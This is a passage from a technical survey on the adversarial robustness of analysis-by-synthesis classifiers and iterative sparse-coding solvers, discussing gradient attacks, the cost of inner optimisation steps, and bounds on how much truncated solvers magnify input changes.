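This gives the wrong gradient if the model stops before it settles.

Classifiers that use analysis by synthesis can be simpler to attack. If a class's score depends only on the smallest distance ‖x − G(z)‖², where G(z) is an image the class's model can generate, then at the minimum a small change in z has almost no effect on the score. The attacker can therefore hold z fixed when working out how to change x, and the direction that most improves the target's score points straight towards G(z). The attacker loses this advantage if the search for z is inexact, and G(z) may also jump from one image to another as the input changes.

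The inner steps also affect how much computation an attack needs. With T = 50, an attack with 100 outer steps makes 5,000 inner updates in the forward passes and up to 5,000 in the backward passes. Counting this as 200 queries makes the attack appear to need no more computation than the same attack on an ordinary network.

Cazenavette, Murdoch and Lucey (2020), in *Architectural Adversarial Robustness*, tested deep pursuit, a method that treats the activity of all layers of a convolutional network as one sparse coding problem and updates the layers for a fixed number of iterations. On CIFAR-10, networks with more iterations kept higher accuracy under attack, and skip connections reduced the number of iterations needed.

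The attack was untargeted FGSM, so it used the gradient only once. More inner steps may have made the networks more robust, or may only have made the loss more curved, so that one long step became less effective. Running PGD with several values of K for each T would help separate these explanations. The networks also learned their own inner step sizes, and the reconstruction error rose over the last few iterations. This means they were not simply moving closer to the minimum, and proofs about exact sparse codes don't directly apply to them.

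Sofer, Shaked and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Iterative Optimizers*, studied solvers that contain no learned weights. The solvers had tasks such as recovering a signal from a few measurements. These tasks have no classes to target, so the attacks tried to make the answer as wrong as possible. The researchers differentiated through the solver's iterations and found small perturbations that disturbed several kinds of solver. When a solver runs to convergence on a convex problem, such an attack succeeds by moving the minimum, so a more accurate solver would not help.

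For a solver that stops after T steps, Sofer and colleagues bound how much it can magnify a change in the input. With a constant inner step size μ and dictionary A, their argument gives

μ‖A‖ · (1 + m + m² + … + m^(T−1)), where m = ‖I − μAᵀA‖

and ‖·‖ is the most a matrix can stretch a vector. Their printed formula contains an extra factor of μ, which makes the bound too small when μ is below 1. For the original two-pattern dictionary with μ = 0.5, the bound is 0.63 after one step, 2.1 after five and 3.2 in the limit. The exact code magnifies a change by at most 1.58 while the set of active patterns stays the same.

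If a dictionary has more patterns than pixels, m is at least 1 and the bound grows without limit as T increases. This doesn't mean the model becomes more fragile. Cazenavette and colleagues measured the opposite trend, and the certificate of Sulam and colleagues still gives a finite limit for the exact code. The bound can't show whether extra inner steps help the classifier or hinder the attack.
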